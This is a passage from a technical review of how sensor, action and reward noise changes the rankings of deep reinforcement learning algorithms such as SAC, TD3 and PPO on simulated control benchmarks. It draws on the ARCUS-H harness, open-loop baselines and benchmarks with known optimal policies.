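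| Controller | Squared error, clean | Disturbed | Time-weighted error, clean | Disturbed | Control jitter, clean | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 6.04 | 6.5 | 10.07 | 70.5 | 45.86 | 106.2 |
| PPO | 7.13 | 7.5 | 16.02 | 81.0 | 22.37 | 80.7 |
| TD-MPC2 | 7.58 | 8.0 | 19.76 | 86.0 | 19.15 | 86.5 |
| DDPG | 7.92 | 8.5 | 24.91 | 93.7 | 21.34 | 109.1 |
| TD3 | 8.56 | 9.0 | 18.24 | 89.3 | 10.91 | 43.3 |
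| τ, clean against disturbed | 1 | | 0.8 | | 0.4 | |

The ranking stays the same when the algorithms are compared by squared tracking error. TD3 and TD-MPC2 swap places under time-weighted error, which counts late errors more. The order changes clearly only for jitter in the control signal, where DDPG falls from third place to last. Noise therefore changes the ranking for someone worried about motor wear, but hardly for someone who wants the masses in the right position. The tables also don't include the spread between training runs, and the push and the noise are applied in the same test, so their effects can't be separated.

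In *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025), the order at the top was also stable. SAC beat TD3 and DDPG at every test-noise level, including σ = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on that study's scale. At 2.0, the worst SAC configuration scored about −652,000, while the best results for TD3 and DDPG were around −1,220,000 to −1,270,000. SAC's best configuration declined steadily from −322,800 at σ = 1.0 to −554,200 at σ = 2.0, but TD3's returns rose and fell as the noise increased. This suggests that a single noise level would have been a poor basis for ranking TD3.

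### ARCUS-H: 51 pairs of task and algorithm

*ARCUS-H* (2026), a test harness that Karim Zinebi first released in March 2026 and later expanded, is much larger in scale. It disturbs the observations, actions or rewards of agents that have finished training. The expanded version's results cover 51 pairs of environment and algorithm, from 12 environments and eight algorithms, with ten seeds per pair, eight kinds of stress and 979,200 test episodes.

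Zinebi reports a correlation of only 0.24 between clean reward and stability under stress. Zinebi also reports that under observation noise, SAC "collapsed" at a rate of 92.5% and TD3 at 61.0%, in the same environments and with the same training budget. A pilot with 47 pairs gave almost the same rates, 90.2% and 61.1%. The announcement does not give the size of the noise.

A "collapse" here is, in effect, an episode whose stability score falls below a threshold. In the first version, each run has 40 undisturbed episodes, then 40 under stress and 40 afterwards. The harness combines five measures into the stability score and sets the threshold from the scores of the undisturbed episodes. The threshold should wrongly flag 5% of undisturbed episodes, and Zinebi gives an actual rate of about 6.1% for the expanded version. Competence is only one of the five measures in that version, alongside policy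 consistency, temporal stability, observation reliability and the change in the randomness of actions.

A collapse therefore means that the agent left its own normal range, which is narrow for a very consistent agent, so it can happen without the robot falling or its return dropping sharply. Suppose agent A's undisturbed scores average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and agent B's average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are Gaussian, the 5% thresholds are about 0.884 and 0.718. If noise then lowers both averages by 0.03, A falls below its threshold in 91% of episodes and B in only 15%, although A still has the higher average score. SAC could collapse more often than TD3 and still earn more under noise, so the collapse rates do not necessarily contradict the bus study.

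SAC and TD3 can be compared only on continuous-control tasks, because neither algorithm in its standard form handles discrete actions, so the two rates come from only some of the 12 environments. Zinebi attributes the gap to SAC's entropy bonus and TD3's target smoothing, but comparing the complete algorithms can't isolate the effect of either component.

The correlation of 0.24 means that clean reward accounts for about 6% of the variance in stability (0.24² = 0.058). The announcement's headline figure is 3.7%, but its own R² is 0.057. The calculation uses 255 observations, and each of 51 pairs seems to be counted five times. Treating all 255 as independent gives the published p-value of 0.00011. With 51 independent pairs, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.09 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.48, so clean reward could be unrelated to stability or a moderately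 good guide to it.

Zinebi also reports that 87% of policies change rank between the two lists, by 74.4 places on average. A list of 51 can't produce an average shift that large, so the ranking presumably covers all 255 observations. Two random orders of n items differ by (n² − 1)/(3n) places on average, which is 85 places for 255 items. By this measure, the relationship between the stability and reward rankings is not far from random.

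Even so, it is an order of policies on different tasks, not of algorithms on one task. Here is an invented example with two algorithms and two tasks:

| Task | Algorithm | Clean score | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for noise | A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hard for noise | B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Easy for noise | A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Easy for noise | B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A beats B by both measures on both tasks, so τ is 1 within each task. Across all four rows, however, two pairs agree and four disagree, so τ is −1/3. Task differences alone produce the apparent reordering. Something similar may well happen in ARCUS-H, whose first version found collapse rates of 66–84% on MuJoCo tasks and 33–69% on simpler control tasks under the same stresses. The *MSK-Bench* figures for muscle-driven bodies have the same limitation, because each policy performed a different movement. The DepRL policy for sliding terrain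 shared first place without noise and came fourth of five with action noise of σ = 0.10.

The main result of the first version of *ARCUS-H* was a correlation of 0.14 (p = 0.364) between clean return and the collapse rate when the harness reversed the sign of every reward. In a forum discussion, a reply apparently written with a chatbot objected that reversing rewards can't change how a frozen policy acts. Zinebi agreed that the inversion "only affects the logged reward signal" and promised to separate it from stresses that change behaviour. The expanded version still lists reward corruption among its stresses. If the pooled correlation of 0.24 includes it, that figure doesn't measure behaviour alone.

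### Trained noisy, tested clean

Khraishi and Okhrati's wrapper study of SAC, TD3 and PPO trains agents with noise and tests them in a simulator without it, the reverse of the usual design. It therefore compares how well the algorithms learn from noisy data, not how well the trained policies cope with noise. All agents trained for a million steps, with five seeds for SAC and TD3 and ten for PPO. The study changed observations and rewards but added no action noise.

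Very small noise was enough to reverse the order of SAC and TD3. The table gives average returns after training without noise, with Gaussian observation noise of σ = 0.001 at every step, and with much larger noise of σ = 1.0 on 1% of steps:

| Task | SAC, clean | TD3, clean | SAC, σ = 0.001 | TD3, σ = 0.001 | SAC, σ = 1.0 on 1% | TD3, σ = 1.0 on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,515 | 10,124 | 11,170 | 9,661 | 9,141 | 6,323 |
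| Hopper | 2,928 | 2,935 | 3,556 | 3,208 | 1,589 | 1,910 |
| Humanoid | 4,072 | 4,801 | 5,464 | 5,253 | 5,385 | 4,448 |
| Pusher | −23 | −30 | −23 | −31 | −24 | −43 |
| Walker2D | 4,767 | 4,016 | 4,457 | 3,985 | 3,568 | 2,416 |

After clean training, TD3 leads on three of the five tasks, but with noise of 0.001, SAC leads on all five. TD3's clean leads are all smaller than their standard errors, so noise may not have changed the ranking on those three tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, TD3 leads by 609 points after clean training, with a standard error of about 780.

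Uniform noise also reversed the clean order on HalfCheetah. With errors of ±0.001 on half of the observations, SAC averaged 10,988 and TD3 10,207. The study trained SAC in 24 settings with observation or reward noise of size 0.001, uniform or Gaussian, at various rates. On HalfCheetah, SAC beat its clean score of 9,515 in all 24 and averaged about 11,000. Either tiny noise helps SAC on this task, or the five clean runs scored low by chance. If the noise had no effect, the clean batch would come last of 25 about 4% of the time, which is not especially rare in a study with this many comparisons. If the clean runs had also averaged 11,000, SAC would have led TD3 even without noise.

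The result for σ = 1.0 on HalfCheetah is better supported. With noise in only 1% of observations, SAC kept 96% of its clean score and TD3 kept 62%, which left SAC ahead by 2,818 points, or nearly four standard errors. The evidence that noise changed the gap between them is convincing, even though TD3's lead without noise was not clearly established.

PPO's position is more stable, up to a point. It came last on all five clean tasks, and even its best result with any noise setting stayed below the clean scores of SAC and TD3 on every task. Heavy observation noise probably changed that. With σ = 1.0, the average change in return across the five tasks was:

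| Share of noisy steps | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30% | −73% | −75% |
| 50% | −48% | −94% | −98% |
| 100% | −55% | −92% | −97% |

With noise at every step, SAC's average return was between 108 and 266 on the four locomotion tasks. PPO's clean scores on those tasks were between 754 and 1,806, so it would still be ahead on most of them if it lost about half its return. The ranking therefore seems to reverse, but only under noise far greater than a working sensor would produce. PPO's scores also had less room to fall, because its clean scores were closer to those of an untrained agent.

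The study's best results also need a correction for multiple attempts, because it tested 90 noise settings for SAC and its summary reports the best one for each task. On Hopper, SAC's clean returns have a standard deviation of 957, so an average of five seeds has a standard error of about 428. If none of the settings had any effect and the averages were Gaussian, the best of 90 would still exceed the typical one by about 2.5 standard errors, or roughly 1,060 points, which is more than the actual best gain of 669.

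### How often the order changes by chance

Tanaka and Mahmood added no noise, but their 100 runs per task make it possible to estimate how often a ranking would change without any. Over the last 100,000 training steps, the standard deviation between runs averaged about 133 points for PPO and 85 for SAC, on the Control Suite's scale of 0 to 1,000. Suppose one algorithm is truly 50 points better than another with these spreads. For n seeds each, the standard error of the measured gap is:

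√((133² + 85²)/n)

With five seeds this is about 71 points, larger than the gap itself. If the averages are roughly Gaussian, the chances of error are:

| Seeds per algorithm | Wrong order in one comparison | Two separate comparisons disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 10 | 16% | 27% |
| 20 | 8% | 14% |
| 50 | 1% | 2% |

If researchers train five agents per algorithm without noise and another five with noise that has no effect, the ranking will still appear to change more than a third of the time. Testing the same frozen policies with and without noise makes these chance flips much less likely, because a lucky training run then raises both the clean and the noisy score.

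Averages over few seeds are especially unreliable because returns are often far from Gaussian. Tanaka and Mahmood found that about 68% of the distributions they tested departed significantly from a Gaussian shape. Many were lopsided or had two peaks, one for runs that worked and one for runs that failed. One failed run in five can cut the average by nearly a fifth. Khraishi and Okhrati's clean SAC runs on Humanoid averaged 4,072 with a standard deviation of 1,913, while many of the noisy settings averaged about 5,400 with a standard deviation near 100. One or two failed clean runs would explain most of that difference.

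Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting percentiles, such as the range from the 5th to the 95th. The choice of statistic can itself change a ranking. In the last 100,000 steps, TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher average than TD-MPC (48.7% of the maximum against 48.1%), but its 5th percentile was lower (38.7% against 41.6%). TD-MPC2 is the better choice for someone who can train many agents and keep the good ones, and TD-MPC is better for someone who can train only one.

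Comparing two algorithms requires a confidence interval for the gap between their scores, because their separate intervals can overlap slightly even when the gap is significant. In the clean results of *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, TD3 scored 0.796 (interval 0.746 to 0.837) and the paper's own method, AA-PDA, scored 0.749 (0.699 to 0.794). The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. If these are 95% intervals from independent runs, the gap is 0.047 give or take 0.066, so the order of the two is unresolved. SAC, at 0.904, is clearly ahead of both. In Fujimoto and colleagues' 2018 table, however, TD3 led SAC on all four tasks, so the ranking varies between papers even before noise is added.

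### Tuning on clean tasks

Much of that variation comes from tuning. Fujimoto and colleagues more than doubled DDPG's score on HalfCheetah by changing its settings, and settings can matter just as much under noise. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding an entropy bonus to PPO raised its AUC under action noise on Walker2D from 846 to 2,844, while TRPO scored only 1,296. A finding that TRPO is more robust than PPO therefore applies only to the configurations tested.

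Researchers usually choose those configurations for their clean scores. This can favour settings that produce policies dependent on exact sensors and motors, such as a policy that reacts sharply to every reading. If one algorithm received more tuning than another, its drop in score under noise may be due to the tuning rather than the algorithm. Khraishi and Okhrati avoided uneven tuning by using a public code library's default settings for all three algorithms, but defaults can also suit one algorithm better than another.

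One remedy is to judge each algorithm by a single hyperparameter setting across many tasks, as *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. On 28 Control Suite environments, it found no meaningful difference between independent and slowly drifting exploration noise for DDPG, which had been an open question. The same method would suit robustness tests, where researchers could choose one setting per algorithm by its average performance over clean and noisy versions of some tasks, then compare the algorithms on other tasks.

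### What a ranking change has to show

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that the field's varied metrics and missing significance tests could lead to misleading reports. Showing that noise changes a ranking requires more evidence than an ordinary comparison, because algorithm A must be reliably ahead without noise and algorithm B reliably ahead with it.

A narrowing gap is easier to establish than a reversed ranking. In Ahn and colleagues' Walker2D test with uniform observation noise, the gap between PPO and LipsNet++ shifted by 1,623 points in LipsNet++'s favor from the clean test to the highest noise level. This shift is good evidence that noise hurts PPO more than LipsNet++, even if it only erased PPO's lead.

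For noise in testing, a sound procedure would be:

1. Fix the tasks, noise levels and measure in advance, and give every algorithm the same tuning budget.
2. Train many copies of each algorithm, then test every frozen copy both with and without noise.
3. For each task, draw a new sample of copies at random from the trained ones, allowing repeats, and work out both orders again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report how often A leads without noise and B leads with it.

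This approach treats each trained agent as one piece of evidence. Running more episodes measures each agent more precisely but adds no information about how the next training run will turn out, so the sample size is still ten seeds per pair, even with 979,200 episodes. For noise in training, step 2 needs more agents because each condition requires its own.

Comparing eight algorithms means testing 28 pairs, so even if all were equally good, tests at the 5% level would find about 1.4 significant differences on average at each noise level. Researchers should either correct for multiple comparisons or name beforehand the pairs they care about.

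An experiment would need about 78 seeds per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50-point gap at the 5% significance level, given the spreads that Tanaka and Mahmood measured. It would need about five seeds per algorithm for a 200-point gap.

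## Why a clean score overstates reliability

Training hundreds of agents would show which algorithm has the higher clean score, but not which one to rely on, because every agent would still use the same noise-free sensors and the same robot, and start from nearly the same position.

### Gaits that ignore the sensors

In an exact simulator, a fixed sequence of commands can score as well as a controller that reacts. Take the earlier task of bringing a point from position 1 to position 0. A controller could ignore its sensor, command −1 at the first step and do nothing afterwards. Without noise its cost over 1,000 steps is 1, the same as for the feedback controller with k = 1. If the point starts at 1.005, a shift as large as any in Walker2D, the cost is still only 1.035. With motor errors of half-width 0.1, however, every error stays in the position for good, and the expected cost is:

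1 + σ²(1 + 2 + … + 999) = 1 + 0.00333 × 499,500 ≈ 1,666

The controller with k = 1 has a cost of 4.33 under the same noise.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a controller of this kind gets with simulated robots. It gives each joint a target angle that swings back and forth:

target angle = a · sin(θ + φ) + b

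Each joint has its own amplitude a, center b and time shift φ. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. For Walker2D's six joints that makes 19 adjustable numbers, since one of the shifts is fixed at zero. A search algorithm called CMA-ES tunes them using only the total return of each episode. Nothing in the formula depends on the robot's state, which is what "open-loop" means. A simple motor controller then turns the target into a torque:

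torque = k_p · (target angle − actual angle) − k_d · joint speed

This last step does read the joints, so some feedback remains. But the controller has no information about whether the torso is tipping over.

The team compared it with PPO, SAC, DDPG and augmented random search (ARS), which improves a linear policy through random changes. Each method had a million steps and ten seeds per task:

| Task | Open-loop | PPO | SAC | DDPG | ARS |
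|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 | 265 | 1,241 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 | 11,267 | 2,195 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 | 1,240 | 2,538 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 | 25 | 267 |
| Walker2D | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 | 563 | 444 |

The open-loop controller beat PPO on three tasks and every algorithm on Swimmer, while SAC scored far higher than it did on the other four. (PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2D are identical down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.) A Walker2D robot that stands still for a whole episode earns 1,000, so a score of 1,508 means a slow walk at best. HalfCheetah gives no reward for standing still, and the controller ran at about 2.4 metres per second there. It scored 2,221 even with all its joints swinging in step at a single frequency, so PPO's 1,770 on this task is not evidence that the agent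 learned to correct for disturbances.

Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the first reading in each observation while testing the trained agents. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 or 0.5, or fixed the reading at 0 or at 5. SAC's performance fell quickly. PPO and ARS were the most robust of the learning methods, but they also got worse. The open-loop controller's performance did not fall, which follows from its design, because the noise never reached the motor controller's own joint readings. Its performance did fall when the team pushed the robots with a force of 5 newtons about 50 times per episode.

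SAC agents trained with noise of σ = 0.2 on the same reading held up much better because they had learned to ignore it. The standard SAC agents had come to depend on a reading they didn't need, which an exact simulator never penalises. On Hopper and Walker2D, this reading is the height of the torso, and an offset of 0.2 in it reduced the return of Chen and colleagues' PPO policy by 39%.

The last test used a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints and springs between its motors and legs. The task was to move forward as fast as possible for five seconds. SAC and the simpler open-loop controller each trained for a million steps in simulation, without randomisation, and then ran ten episodes on the robot. SAC was faster in simulation, averaging 0.81 metres per second against the open-loop controller's 0.55, but on the robot it averaged 0.04 and the open-loop controller averaged 0.36.

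SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands. The simulation left out the motors' dynamics, so these commands did no harm there, but on the robot they produced jerky motion that could damage the motors. The comparison covers only one robot and seemingly one trained policy per method, so the gap could be larger or smaller with another SAC run.

### Starting from the same place

Simulators also let agents train and test on much the same states. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) pointed out that an agent with enough data can memorise everything a simulator's random seed produces. They proposed training on one set of starting states and testing on another, as researchers do with images in supervised learning.

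One of their tasks was Thrower, in which a robot arm throws a ball into a box whose position changes between episodes. They trained PPO on between 1 and 100 different starts and tested it on 100 others. In further tests they multiplied the starting positions and velocities by 100, or added Gaussian noise to the observations. Returns are negative, and higher is better:

| Starts in training | Clean test | Starts multiplied by 100 | Noise, σ = 0.32 | Noise, σ = 0.45 |
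|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −110 | −106 | −115 |
| 2 | −75 | −85 | −85 | −100 |
| 5 | −53 | −65 | −69 | −106 |
| 10 | −54 | −71 | −73 | −103 |
| 100 | −50 | −59 | −64 | −94 |

Five training starts were enough for a good clean score on new starts. Agents trained on five or ten starts had clean scores more than 20 points higher than agents trained on two, but did no better at the higher noise level. Agents trained on varied starts learned to handle new throws but remained almost as dependent on exact readings. A harder version with five boxes, only one of which counts, needed more than 100 starts.

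Zhang and colleagues also tested memorisation directly. They divided the state space into three regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random factor that differed between starts. Agents trained from one start learned the false rewards. With 100 starts, the false rewards were no longer consistent with one another, and the agents mostly learned the real task.

Walker2D has no random target and its starting states hardly vary, so training on it is more like training from one start than from 100. A good policy settles into nearly the same gait every time, so the clean test never measures how it behaves in other states. Noise matters partly because it pushes the robot into those states.

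### Tasks with a known best policy

The range of starting states can also change which algorithm performs best. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this from tasks whose best possible policy is known. To build these tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues chose the best achievable cost first and then solved for physics that make it correct. Designers usually fix the physics and the reward, and then nobody can calculate the best achievable return.

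A task with a single number s as its state shows how this works. Each step costs s² + a², the discount factor is 0.9, and the designer wants the lowest possible total cost from state s to be 2s². The method then gives these physics and this best action:

s′ = 1.247s + a, with a = −0.802s

To check, the cost of the first step is s² + 0.643s² = 1.643s². The next state is 0.445s, and its discounted future cost is 0.9 × 2 × 0.198s² = 0.357s², so the total is 2s².

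If random errors with variance σ² now disturb the physics at every step, the best action stays the same, but the lowest possible cost rises by a constant:

0.9 × 2σ² / (1 − 0.9) = 18σ²

With σ = 0.1 the increase is 0.18, so the best cost from s = 1 rises from 2 to 2.18. Suppose a trained agent costs 2.05 without noise and 2.60 with it. An ordinary benchmark would show only the increase of 0.55. Here the best cost is known, so researchers can tell that 0.18 of the increase was unavoidable. The other 0.37 is due to the agent, whose cost went from 0.05 above the best policy's to 0.42 above it.

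Noisy sensors need an extra step, because an agent that sees the exact state is an unfair standard for one that doesn't. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, split the loss into two parts:

total loss = (agent's cost − best cost with noisy sensors) + (best cost with noisy sensors − best cost with exact sensors)

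They call the first part the learning gap and the second the information penalty. In the earlier one-step example, where an agent lost 0.25 by trusting its reading completely, the learning gap accounted for 0.05 of the loss and the information penalty for 0.2. When the physics is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter provides the reference.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five algorithms to control simulated arms with several links, either from varied starting states or always from the same one. A2C is an older on-policy algorithm. The figures give the cost above the optimum as a multiple of the optimal cost, with 95% confidence intervals, so lower is better:

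| Algorithm | Varied starts | One fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 59 (36 to 86) | 1,530 (761 to 2,690) |
| SAC | 165 (46 to 347) | 1,510 (800 to 2,440) |
| PPO | 332 (49 to 845) | 65 (37 to 96) |
| DDPG | 2,290 (912 to 3,830) | 648 (251 to 1,340) |
| A2C | 2,360 (1,930 to 2,790) | 1,110 (458 to 2,150) |

TD3 ranks first from varied starts but last from a fixed start, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.4. PPO clearly leads from a fixed start, but TD3's lead from varied starts is not clear because its interval overlaps with those of SAC and PPO. Rankings also can't show how far the algorithms are from the known optimum. All of them did badly, and even the winners had a cost about 60 times that of the best policy.

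The team argues that varied starts fill the replay buffers of TD3 and SAC with diverse data, while PPO's small policy updates suit a narrow range of states. This explanation must be incomplete, because Gymnasium's walking tasks also start from almost the same position every time, and TD3 and SAC do well on them.

### One version of a task

A benchmark usually includes one version of each task, such as one robot with fixed limb lengths, to represent all the others. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues checked whether rankings stay the same when the version changes. They trained a separate agent for each version, so no agent was tested on a version it hadn't trained on.

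Their main example was traffic lights, where earlier work had compared methods on very few junctions. The team compared four learning methods with two conventional ones, a tuned fixed timetable and a rule called max pressure. The score is the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under an untuned timetable, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. On a single junction in Ingolstadt, a PPO-based method called IPPO scored a respectable 0.84, and the tuned fixed timetable looked weak. On 164 junctions from Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type is, IPPO had the worst score, 1.7, and both conventional methods beat all four learning methods.

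The same thing happened on standard control tasks. Four algorithms tied with perfect scores on the usual version of cart-pole, but some were clearly worse than others across 576 versions. In a task where a small aircraft flies through an obstacle course, PPO and TRPO performed equally well on one course, but PPO led by about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 on another. Scores also tended to be highest on the easiest version of a task, so a benchmark that simplifies the task will overstate how well the algorithms perform.

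Even two published versions of the same robot can disagree. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared the one-legged Hopper in OpenAI Gym with the one in the DeepMind Control Suite, using 30 seeds. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra joint in its torso, and its episodes continue after a fall. The study tested SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the physics, MBPO and ALM:

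| Version of Hopper | Order |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Gym | MBPO and ALM level with SAC or ahead of it |
| DeepMind Control Suite | SAC ahead, MBPO and ALM with no reward at all |

Voelcker and colleagues removed the rule about falls from the Gym version to test whether it caused the difference. MBPO did poorly without the rule, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before, so the rule explains only part of the difference. TD-MPC2 does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so not all model-based methods fail there.

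Rankings also changed across the tasks with known optimal policies. In Ouerdane and colleagues' tests, PPO and SAC led on a simulated quadrotor, but SAC and DDPG led on tasks whose best policy switches abruptly between actions, and PPO was much worse. All of these reversals occurred without faulty sensors. A ranking that changes when a joint is added to the robot is a poor basis for predicting how the algorithms will perform with noisy sensors.

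### Rare falls and repeated tuning

Averaging returns over episodes can hide failures that would rule out a policy in practice. Suppose agent A earns 4,700 on Walker2D in 95% of episodes but falls almost immediately in the other 5%, earning 100. Agent B earns 4,300 every time and never falls. A has the higher clean score, with an average of 4,470, although it falls about once every two and a half minutes. A test of ten episodes has a 60% chance of including none of A's falls. Even 100 episodes without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of 3%.

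Average results can also hide how much an algorithm's performance varies between tasks. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an experiment in which two versions of PPO were each trained on 80 control problems with known optima. The versions differed only in their optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network's weights. One version's costs, relative to the optimum, had 2.6 times the variance of the other's (p ≈ 0.00002). In the tests with a fixed start, some of SAC's and TD3's results were also far worse than their typical ones.

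Tuning can fit an algorithm to the quirks of particular tasks as well as to exact signals. All the algorithms in the Hopper study first appeared in papers that used the Gym version, which may be one reason MBPO and ALM failed on the Control Suite version. A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns a set of distinct behaviors without any reward. It learned various ways of moving on Gym's Hopper, but only learned to fall into different poses on the Control Suite's. Voelcker and colleagues concluded that ending the episode after a fall was in effect part of how the algorithm worked.

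Task designers can overfit too. The standard pendulum task penalises high torque, and Jayawardana and colleagues suspect that this penalty suits the standard pendulum's weight, which would explain why agents fail with a heavier one. On Swimmer, Raffin and colleagues had to raise the discount factor to 0.9999 for the learning algorithms because the settings from the original papers didn't carry over.

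### The case for clean benchmarks

A clean benchmark tests only whether an algorithm can learn a difficult movement at all. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark, which tests a method for producing policies, from an engineer's simulator, which is used to produce one policy for one machine. Exact signals are an advantage when testing a method, because if an agent fails on a clean task, the cause must lie in its learning, while on a noisy task some of the lost performance may be unavoidable.

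Tasks without noise are also easy to repeat. Despite their criticism, Zhang and colleagues defended simulators as controllable benchmarks because laboratories can share a program, unlike the real world. With so little randomness, a few test episodes can measure an agent's performance fairly well. In Raffin and colleagues' tests, a million steps on HalfCheetah took PPO 10 minutes on an ordinary processor and SAC 30 minutes on a graphics processor. Noise would add conditions to test, and each condition needs more episodes or more trained agents.

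Noise doesn't always change what the agent should learn. In the one-number task above, the best action is −0.802s at every noise level. Ouerdane and colleagues show that this holds whenever the costs are quadratic and the errors in the physics are independent, with mean zero and finite variance. On such a task, adding noise to the benchmark makes the scores less precise without changing the best policy. Agents trained without noise sometimes do best in noisy tests.

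These are good reasons to keep clean benchmarks, but they don't show that a clean score predicts reliability. The control task for a walking robot that can fall doesn't have quadratic costs, and the robot's safest gait may well depend on the noise. Researchers can also partly avoid the loss of comparability. Ibrahim and colleagues gave every algorithm the same starting states and the same sequence of random errors, so that none had an easier test.

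### Faults that independent noise leaves out

A stronger objection is that a noisy benchmark can mislead as well. Most of them add a new, independent error at every step, while real sensors drift, respond late or stop working. The table adds two such faults to the earlier 1,000-step costs of the two feedback controllers, again with errors only in the reading:

| Fault | Cost of k = 1 | Cost of k = 0.2 |
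|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| Independent uniform errors of ±0.1 | 4.33 | 3.15 |
| Constant error of 0.1 | 10.99 | 12.26 |
| Reading one step late | 667 | 2.41 |
| Reading stuck at 0.1 for the last 100 steps | 3,285 | 134 |

When the reading is late, the fast controller keeps correcting for a position the point has already left, so the point swings between −1 and 1 forever. A reader could not predict this from the modest gap in the noise test, 4.33 against 3.15.

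Independent noise is also the easiest kind to filter out. Averaging the last 25 readings cuts its standard deviation to a fifth but does not reduce a constant error. It also makes the information 12 steps old on average, which is about a tenth of a second on Walker2D. An agent with such a filter could rank higher in a noisy benchmark and then do worse on a robot whose sensors already respond late.

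In the cart-pole and *MSK-Bench* tests too, errors that persisted over time did far more damage than independent ones. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian noise in their benchmark includes neither frequent extreme errors nor persistent ones. Ouerdane and colleagues extended the method to extreme errors, but not to persistent ones.

Researchers can also tune agents to a fixed noise test. Raffin and colleagues' SAC agents ignored a noisy height reading, which worked because the tasks didn't require it. A robot that has to step over obstacles could trip if it ignored the same reading.

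## Which standard algorithms and components lose least

No standard algorithm loses least under all three types of noise (observation, action and reward). SAC kept far more of its HalfCheetah score than TD3 when 1% of training observations were noisy, but it collapsed more often than TD3 in *ARCUS-H*. Looking at components separately is more useful, because a component such as SAC's entropy bonus acts on one part of learning and may do nothing against noise that enters elsewhere.

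### The entropy bonus and safe actions

When an agent is close to falling, some actions will make it fall. A policy that avoids them has fewer actions to choose from, which lowers the maximum entropy bonus it can get from SAC for varying its actions. With n safe actions, its entropy is at most ln n.

In the cliff example of Massiani and colleagues, the agent has four moves in the open and three beside the edge. The highest possible entropy therefore falls from ln 4 = 1.386 to ln 3 = 1.099, a loss of 0.288α per step at temperature α. At α = 4 the loss is 1.15, slightly more than the 1-point penalty for an extra step, so a detour can be worthwhile. The agent also has a reason to avoid states farther away if many moves from them lead to the edge.

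SAC can learn this even though it is off-policy. Its critic's target, unlike Q-learning's, averages over the random actions the policy may take next, so a state where a random slip would be fatal gets a lower value.

The entropy bonus works only if the penalty for failure is large enough. The best policy under this bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α is the temperature. If a fatal action is worth 10 points less than a safe one, the policy chooses it about 1/22,000 as often at α = 1, but 1/12 as often at α = 4. A higher temperature therefore requires a larger penalty. Massiani and colleagues proved that above some finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is always safe.

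They tested SAC on modified versions of Pendulum and Hopper, training without noise at ten fixed temperatures with 25 seeds each. In testing, they took each policy's most likely action, added uniform noise of half-width ε and ran 100 episodes per policy. The pendulum starts upright and earns most by leaning at 40 degrees, an angle its motor is too weak to hold. Passing 90 degrees ends the episode with a penalty of 90. The Hopper receives a penalty for falling (the paper gives both 300 and 500 points). Torques range from −2 to 2 on Pendulum and from −1 to 1 on Hopper. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a failure:

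| Temperature | Pendulum, ε = 0 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 2.0 | Hopper, ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 59 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 86 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 89 | 85 | 83 | 48 |

On Hopper with ε = 0.5, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 31% to 92%, a gap of more than seven standard errors. At a temperature of 1.0, results varied widely between seeds, and some policies fell even without noise.

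Raising the temperature also lowered the clean return. The pendulum stood more upright, further from the angle with the highest reward. The Hopper moved more slowly, and in some runs at high temperatures it learned to stand still. The test counts standing still as a success, so the table doesn't show whether a high temperature also gives a higher return under noise. It also doesn't show that SAC tolerates action noise better than other algorithms, because the study tested no others on these tasks.

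The benefit of an entropy bonus should also depend on the task. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so there are no fatal actions for the bonus to steer the agent away from. In Walker2D the agent can fall, and Zhao and colleagues found that an entropy bonus more than tripled PPO's combined score on this task under action noise. During training, many SAC implementations lower the temperature, which sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Massiani and colleagues advise against this if robustness matters.

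### SAC and wrong readings

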